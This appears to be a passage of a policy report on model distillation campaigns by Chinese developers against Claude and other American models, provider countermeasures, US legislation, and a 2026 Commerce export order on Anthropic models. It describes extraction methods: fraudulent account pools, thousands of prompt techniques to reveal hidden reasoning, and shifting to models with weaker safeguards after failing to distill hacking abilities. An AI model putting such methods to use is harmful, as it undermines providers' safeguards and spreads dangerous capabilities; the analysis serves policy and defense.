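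Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide or summarize it. This reasoning is especially useful to a copier because it shows the steps as well as the result. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks. After fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

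DeepSeek published a more precise measurement in its 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, though for distillation from its own model. It trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a 2024 mathematics contest, against 47 percent for the same base model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation. Distillation therefore worked much better than reinforcement learning for a model of that size. A frontier developer with a stronger base model and access to only part of a rival's reasoning might gain much less.

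Anthropic says its own research found that distillation significantly improved coding, data analysis, tool use and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. The research also found that distilling general reasoning can improve a model's dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the collected text contains little on those subjects. Anthropic gave no scores for either finding.

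A student model needs a capable base model to start with, and it doesn't learn facts that never come up in the teacher's answers. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over reliably either, since a copier has no reason to keep examples of refusals. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a campaign, which probably varies with the target skill, the student's architecture and the copier's ability to use the data.

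Distillation does not move the teacher's weights. The student starts with its own weights, often different in number and arrangement, and the copier trains them on its own computers. A control on exporting the teacher's weights therefore does not apply.

### The February disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly about programming and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had only about 150,000, or less than 1 percent. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind finished answers, grade other answers, and write replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy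 Chinese censors.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not be unusual for a legitimate business. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the three companies. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half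 its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models, so the switch alone would prove little. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the logs that would let others check it.

Two competitors, OpenAI and Google, made similar accusations that month. In a February 12 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect its models' outputs automatically and of hiding behind third-party services that forward requests. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.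 All three companies compete with the developers they accused, but their accounts support one another on the basic methods.

### The larger campaigns of the summer

Anthropic's later figures were much larger than those from February. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it attributed 151 million exchanges to those operators. The table gives the counts from Anthropic's February disclosure and September report.

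| Developer | Disclosed in February | Disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
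| SenseTime | None | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one per account every 100 seconds. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic says Alibaba used the collected reasoning to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen.

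These counts measure traffic, some of which was not copying in the narrow sense. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building its reinforcement learning systems.

Some developers obtained training data using prompts from real conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Xiaomi replayed users' conversations with its own models to Claude. It had offered an extended free trial of one of those models, which Anthropic suspects was partly meant to attract developers whose sessions Xiaomi could reuse. Providers will find this copying hard to recognize because people wrote the prompts for ordinary purposes.

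Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). According to eSecurity Planet, China's Ministry of Commerce responded on September 9 to a joint advisory that American security agencies issued that month. The ministry said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique. The ministry is right about the technique, and the American companies agree, but its defense does not address the fake accounts.

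### What the answers might have cost

Nobody has published what the copiers paid, so this is a rough estimate. If each exchange produced 3,000 tokens at a price of $15 per million tokens, the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February would contain 48 billion tokens and cost $720,000. Alibaba's 151 million would contain 453 billion tokens and cost about $6.8 million.

Both assumptions could be several times too high or too low. Long programming sessions cost more because the customer also pays for the text it sends. But some resellers used stolen cards and keys, and the copiers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

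On these assumptions, the February exchanges cost less than 1 percent of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, and Alibaba's cost about 9 percent. The percentages are probably lower for newer frontier models, which cost more to train. The copier still has to pay for its own base model, chips and engineers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 300 times as many as the February campaigns would have produced. The answers can improve a model's skills late in training but can't replace the rest of the training.

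In their advisory, the agencies call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. At the same assumed price, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February would have cost DeepSeek less than $7,000. DeepSeek surely collected more than that from several companies, but buying the data would probably add little to the $5.6 million. The agencies' point is stronger if "true cost" means what American companies spent to build the models that produced the data.

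### Does Chinese progress rest on distillation?

American officials have made strong claims about the importance of these campaigns. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that distillation was the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. In a joint report published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

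The committees had spent seven months studying why American companies adopt Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Such evidence shows who uses Chinese models and why, but it reveals little about how their developers trained them. The committees also drew on classified briefings and the agencies' advisory, so their finding is only partly independent of the advisory.

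The advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and later updated both. The updates may explain some of the entries, but models that did not yet exist cannot have contributed to the original R1, which persuaded many people that China was catching up.

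In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that distillation explains less of China's AI progress than many in Washington believe. He accepts that it helps Chinese developers get reasoning started in their models. But he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot itself developed its method of coordinating many AI agents. He expects that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

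The developers' behavior is evidence that they valued the data. One of them sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to learn which would reveal its reasoning. A company wouldn't go to that trouble, or replace thousands of banned accounts, for a trivial benefit. But the data could still account for only a modest part of their models' ability.

A developer that lost access to Claude could instead distill an open-weight model, including another Chinese company's, or use its own larger model as a teacher. The gain from copying Claude is therefore how much better it was as a teacher than the best of these alternatives. None of the American claims measures this difference.

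Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such watermarks would show that American outputs were in the training data, but not how much they improved the Chinese models. Weaker traces, such as a model calling itself Claude, can also come from AI-written text on the public internet.

On this evidence, distillation probably saved Chinese developers months of work on reasoning and programming, where they concentrated their queries. The published evidence does not support the stronger claim that distillation is the core of their progress. Anthropic also has an interest in that claim, because it supports chip controls and argues that fast Chinese progress has wrongly made them look ineffective.

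Anthropic also argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, which would make chip controls a remedy for it. Building the base model and doing heavy reinforcement learning do require them, but training on collected text depends on them much less. By the 6ND formula in the AI Diffusion Rule, training on 48 billion tokens would take about 0.3 percent of the computing power that DeepSeek used to train V3 on its original data.

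### Making the answers less useful

Providers have concentrated on hiding reasoning. Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning before responding. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect signs of distillation, and it tries to link suspicious accounts to one organization so it can ban them together.

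Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, that its new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's testers extracted protected reasoning from earlier prompts in 54 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

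These are large improvements, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. A distiller who found a better-hidden route would look to Anthropic like one who had given up. Ordinary answers also remain useful for training. If Alibaba's exchanges fell by 90 percent, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as in the three campaigns disclosed in February combined.

The coming year should show more clearly how much distillation matters. If Chinese developers depended heavily on reasoning from American models and have lost access to most of it, their next models should fall further behind, though better chips or new training methods could hide the effect.

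Measures against distillation also affect honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the classifiers' false positives below 0.1 percent, or fewer than 1,000 per million legitimate requests, but a customer can still have a legitimate request blocked and pay for it. O'Shei objects that customers who run AI agents need to see the reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

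NSA, CISA and FBI recommend the more aggressive measure of subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful to them. This could work well, because a copier may not notice until it has trained a model on the bad data. But a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would also get worse answers without knowing it, whereas with an error message the customer would at least know that something had happened.

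Strong safeguards on one model can push copiers toward another. Zhipu tried to distill the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable and gave up. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Suing a distiller

American providers' terms of service generally forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, so a distiller with an account has probably broken a contract. But the party that agreed to the terms was often a reseller using a false name, and a company that buys transcripts from a vendor never agreed to them. Alibaba would be a more promising defendant than DeepSeek because its shares trade in New York.

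Copyright is probably weaker still. American law requires a human author, so a developer has a poor claim to text that its model wrote. The claim would also be awkward. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that media organizations and artists are suing American developers for training on their material without permission or payment. A developer that called training on its outputs theft would be helping those plaintiffs.

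Trade-secret law is hard to apply for a different reason, since answers that a provider sells to almost anyone are hardly secret. Reasoning that the model keeps hidden from users is a better candidate for protection. Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify, and says the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may fit better because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a policy research group, also doubts that existing law is enough against large campaigns with state links.

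### Entity listings and sanctions

Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List. To list a company, BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests, and the February disclosures appear to meet that standard for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In January 2026 the government began considering sales of some advanced chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case. A listing would restore a presumption of denial for those three companies.

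Zhipu's case suggests that an Entity List designation does little to stop distillation itself. BIS added Zhipu to the list in January 2025 for helping to modernize the Chinese military, and the company ran its campaign against Claude about a year and a half later. A listing does not clearly cover the use of a hosted model.

Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would reach further. Under the plan in Just Security, the President would first forbid American cloud companies to provide the listed developers with computing power for training. The government would also sanction the resellers and the individuals who ran the campaigns. It would block all dealings with the developers only if the campaigns continued. The author worries most about retaliation, since China could restrict exports of critical minerals. Blocking a developer could also disrupt foreign and American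 businesses that use its products.

Bessent threatened sanctions on July 21, soon after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Fable while evading detection. Fedasiuk supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because anyone who can see a model's outputs can turn them into training data. This distinction seems right. It is also practical, because the government can prove that someone used false identities without proving how much distillation improved a model.

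### H.R. 8283 and the other bills

Kratsios had set out the administration's position in a memo of April 23. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the memo on campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract abilities from American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the main bill on the subject the day before, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

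That bill is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it with John Moolenaar on April 15. According to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, and passage by the House and the Senate is pending. The bill will expire if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

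As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign parties that conduct "model extraction attacks" or sell the accounts that make them possible. The department would publish a list of the attackers, a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the President could block their property. The bill would also create a confidential channel for developers to report attacks to the Commerce Department. It would not require a license to use a hosted model or define that use as an export.

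The bill defines an attack broadly, as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model by someone who gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or violates terms of service that forbid such training. The government could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries. An "entity of concern" includes any foreign party that conducts such an attack, wherever it is based. A French startup that used its own name, paid for access and trained a small model on Claude's answers could therefore face sanctions for breaking Anthropic's terms. A better definition would also require fraud or evasion. The Center for Data Innovation likewise wants changes so that the bill does not discourage legitimate research.

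IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends amendments on cooperation with industry. It also recommends that the White House follow up its own April memo with specific ways to hold distillers accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides announced in October, is milder. Johnson reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing of open models. The guidance could help smaller developers and cloud companies that don't have investigators like Anthropic's, but it would not penalize distillers.

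Whitesides also sponsors the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with Representative Bob Latta and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks. His office's announcement, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, describes it as a way for developers to share information about security threats and coordinate their responses. Without the bill, competitors that exchange information about customers may worry about antitrust and privacy law.

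Sharing information is probably the most useful of these measures in the short term. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a company that identifies one reseller's network may expose several distillers. Shared information could also have warned the other American developer that Zhipu was about to target it. Resellers have good reason not to take part, so developers would also need help from the cloud platforms and payment companies that the resellers use.

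## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models

The bills against distillation would leave ordinary use of a hosted model outside export law. But on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department treated such use as an export and ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

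### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, an article in Cyber Security News, adds that the requirement covered releases to foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees,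 and would last until BIS revised or rescinded it.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that night and left its older models available.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

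### What each side said

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave Anthropic no specific facts to support this. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

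An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. These accounts could all be true if officials changed their minds after seeing Amazon's report.

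Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. It later said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

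Anthropic's best argument is the comparison with other models. If a foreign intelligence service could get the same help from a Chinese model, blocking its access to Fable 5 would have achieved little. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only what Amazon had found. Officials may have worried more about a broader bypass, which could have given the public the abilities that Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5's partners. The government has not published the evidence that would show whether such a fear was reasonable.

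Some observers suspected another motive. Relations between Anthropic and the administration had broken down earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models and that public guidance on the threat would end the speculation.

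### Two legal grounds

Commerce cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. A frontier model with strong hacking abilities could plausibly qualify as such a technology, and interim controls under the statute include informing a person that a license is required.

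The power applies, however, to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what basis it had for skipping it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Commerce could hardly have completed the process for two models released three days earlier. It might argue that BIS had already named AI as a broad category in 2018, when it asked for comments on emerging technologies. That argument seems weak, because BIS was then asking how to identify technologies that needed control and had not yet chosen any.

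The department also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR. That section lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be used in, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but calls a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, "without precedent".

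The risk of diversion does little to explain why a Canadian programmer with no link to any intelligence service needed a license when an American colleague did not. A worldwide requirement is easier to defend than it first appears, because diversion can start anywhere. For example, a Chinese intelligence unit could use an account opened in Singapore. But American customers can also resell access, so the same reasoning would justify checks on them. Commerce could have limited the order to listed countries, companies they control, and resellers.

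Both powers also let Commerce require a license only for an export, reexport or transfer, and do not turn some other transaction into one of these. If using a hosted model is not an export, the letter's license requirement applied only to transfers of the weights and other controlled material. Anthropic could then have kept its customers and only stopped foreign staff from working with the weights. Few companies would have tested this reading after Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". His June 26 letter, which allowed trusted partners to "access" Mythos 5, also makes clear that he meant to control use.

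Commerce had another option that suited hosted models better. Section 744.6 of the EAR covers services that support weapons programs and military intelligence, and it lets BIS inform Americans that they need a license for activities that could involve such support. Commerce could have used it against access from China or Russia without claiming that anyone was exporting a model. It would have been much harder to apply to all foreigners.

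### Is access an export?

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an expansion from transfers of technology to the "mere usage" of AI models. Whether the EAR allow this depends partly on what the user receives. An export to a user abroad requires that something leave the United States, while an export to a foreign national in California requires that someone release technology or source code to that person. In both cases, the user receives only the model's answers.

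Commerce might argue that access gradually hands over the model itself, since Chinese developers had used distillation to copy some of Claude's abilities. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

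The comparison is strongest for foreign nationals in the United States, since sending object code abroad is an export. But a customer abroad does not receive Fable 5 in object form either. The distillation argument is also too narrow to justify an order this broad. At most, it shows that someone who makes millions of carefully designed queries receives some of the model's abilities, which does not describe a person who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

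A stronger argument is that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the EAR define technology as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using an item the regulations cover. An answer that helps someone build or operate a controlled tool for cyberattacks might therefore qualify. Even if the weights stay where they are, the provider plainly releases the answer, because the user can read it, and sends it abroad if the user is there.

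This theory seems right for some answers. Just Security had earlier argued that frontier models can probably generate controlled technical information, such as code for a missile guidance system. BIS allowed for the same result in its 2014 opinion, when it said that cloud use could involve an export of technology even without an export of software. The control list also covers technology used to develop "intrusion software", with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. A model that gave a foreign user detailed, unpublished instructions of this kind might well have caused an export.

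Controlling the whole model goes much further than controlling those answers. Most answers contain no controlled technology, and much of the rest may repeat published information, which the EAR generally exclude. Commerce named the two models in its letter but did not identify any category of answers or any controlled item that the answers would help develop. Harvard Law Review adds that answers a model has not yet written are at most potential technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

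Rozenshtein recognizes that a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification: that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Export law is often preventive, since an exporter must obtain a license before the harm occurs. But an exporter can normally classify what it wants to send, and nobody can classify every answer a model might give. If officials had shown that Fable 5 regularly gave foreigners controlled information, they would have had a reasonable case for suspending access until Anthropic fixed the problem, but the public record does not show that it did.

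Commerce could also treat the model itself as technology. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had controlled an AI model rather than its weights or source code, and notes that Commerce did not explain which controlled items the model was necessary to develop, produce or use. Commerce would also have to show that a prompt and a reply reveal the model, when they reveal what it can do but not how to build it.

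BIS's past statements also favor Anthropic. Its three cloud opinions were still on its website in June, and it had expressly left API access out of the control on weights it created in 2025. An agency can change its interpretation, but it is normally expected to explain why, especially when a whole industry has relied on the old one.

Congress was still considering whether to give BIS this kind of power. According to Latham & Watkins, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, and the bill was awaiting action in a Senate committee. Critics of the order infer from the bill that BIS did not already have the authority. The bill is only modest evidence for this, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency arguably has, and one chamber cannot settle what an existing law means. BIS's consistent practice is better evidence that it lacked the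 authority.

Harvard Law Review suggests another defense for Anthropic, the EAR's exclusion for widely available software. This defense seems weak for the weights, which Anthropic never published, but it creates a problem for Commerce's theory. There was a release only if using Fable 5 revealed the model's technology, and in that case Anthropic had been revealing it since June 9 to nearly anyone who signed up, which comes close to publication. Commerce could answer that Anthropic's terms restrict what customers do with the outputs. The problem also does not arise for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

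These arguments suggest that the EAR covered particular answers containing controlled technology but not access to a hosted model as such. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that, under the opposite view, a deemed export could occur when the model and its user were both in the United States. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could affect other cloud products, particularly cybersecurity tools that find software vulnerabilities.

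The President's emergency economic powers would not have been an easy alternative. Treasury Department sanctions under those powers already cover some cloud services for Russia. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

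Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., asking a judge to set the order aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company also planned to seek a preliminary injunction and described its losses as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

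Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion also relied on its contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. Legion further argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. That argument would be stronger against sanctions, because the emergency powers act provides the protection, whereas Commerce had relied on ECRA.

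ECRA also made the suit harder to win by exempting most actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore had to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its authority, not just that it had acted unreasonably or explained itself badly. Legion's argument about access and release suited that test well because it concerned whether there was any export for Commerce to license.

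Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, and no ruling appears to have followed. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted and probably made the case moot, leaving no live dispute for a judge to decide. Legion could argue that the government might issue a similar order at any time and withdraw it before a court could act. Judges sometimes accept such arguments, but Legion would have to show a realistic risk of this happening to it again.

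### No interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. His prepared statement, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, covered the agency's enforcement record and budget and did not mention the order. When committee members asked about it, Kessler said that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He explained that is-informed letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

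Kessler is probably right about section 744.22(b), which lets BIS notify a company directly. But his answer does not address section 4817, which requires an interagency process before controls are imposed. Commerce cited both provisions, so it may argue that section 744.22(b) was sufficient by itself. It would then have to defend a worldwide restriction using only a rule about military intelligence in particular countries.

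Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to the White House had led to the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". BIS may not have done this evaluation itself, since Kessler said the task belonged elsewhere in the department and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

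According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary of their opinion is accurate, it weakens the case for an order that took effect within hours, although strong safeguards can still fail.

Several members objected to the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler described the order as a step toward government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. When asked whether the administration would set public rules for the industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

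### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and any mistake could have been a violation.

A provider usually knows a user's email address, payment details and apparent location, but none of these shows citizenship or permanent residence. To the provider, a French engineer in Ohio on a work visa looks much like her American neighbor, and an American on holiday in Paris may look French. A passport check would identify the engineer as French, but it would not show whether she had a green card, in which case she would not count as a foreign person.

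Business customers are even harder to check. When a company connects its software to Claude through the API, Anthropic sees the company's key but may not know which employee or outside customer wrote a prompt. To comply, Anthropic would have had to rely on thousands of companies to check their own users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

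Even a very good check would make many errors at this scale. If 100 million foreign users had tried to sign in and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would have given 100,000 people access without a license. Civil penalties do not always require fault, so a lawyer would have struggled to recommend anything but a complete shutdown.

The shutdown also cut off allies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangers, lost access while it was evaluating them. Rozenshtein points out that a nationality rule could also keep Anthropic's own foreign researchers from working on the weakness that had worried the government. If Anthropic had introduced identity checks, a foreign intelligence officer would have been the person most likely to have a convincing fake American identity ready.

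R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in arguing that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as warehouses and serial numbers. Companies have long controlled which foreign employees can open particular technical files. But they can do this because they know their employees. A public AI service has very little information about most of its users and can't gather what it would need in an evening.

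The June 26 exemption avoided the problem by naming approved organizations and covering their foreign employees, so Anthropic needed to know only which organization held an account. This approach can work for a specialized model such as Mythos 5, but it would have helped little with Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to the general public.

### The voluntary framework

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners on June 26, at the government's request. Anthropic promised expanded early access for government testers and faster reports of weaknesses in its safeguards.

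According to Kessler, developers now know that BIS can use the "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they ignore this route. A developer may therefore feel it has little choice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the administration had still not published the framework in October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

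Mayer Brown suggests a more open alternative, a temporary control-list category called 0Y521, which BIS can use for newly important items while it works out a permanent classification. Every developer could then see from the published entry which technical features trigger a control. But the entry would still control the model as an item, so Commerce would again have to show that a foreigner who only uses the model receives an export.

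## Renting restricted chips abroad: Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian data centers

A Chinese developer that loses access to American models can still train its own. Until November 2026, it could legally do this by renting American chips in another country, even though it was not allowed to buy them.

### From purchase to finished model

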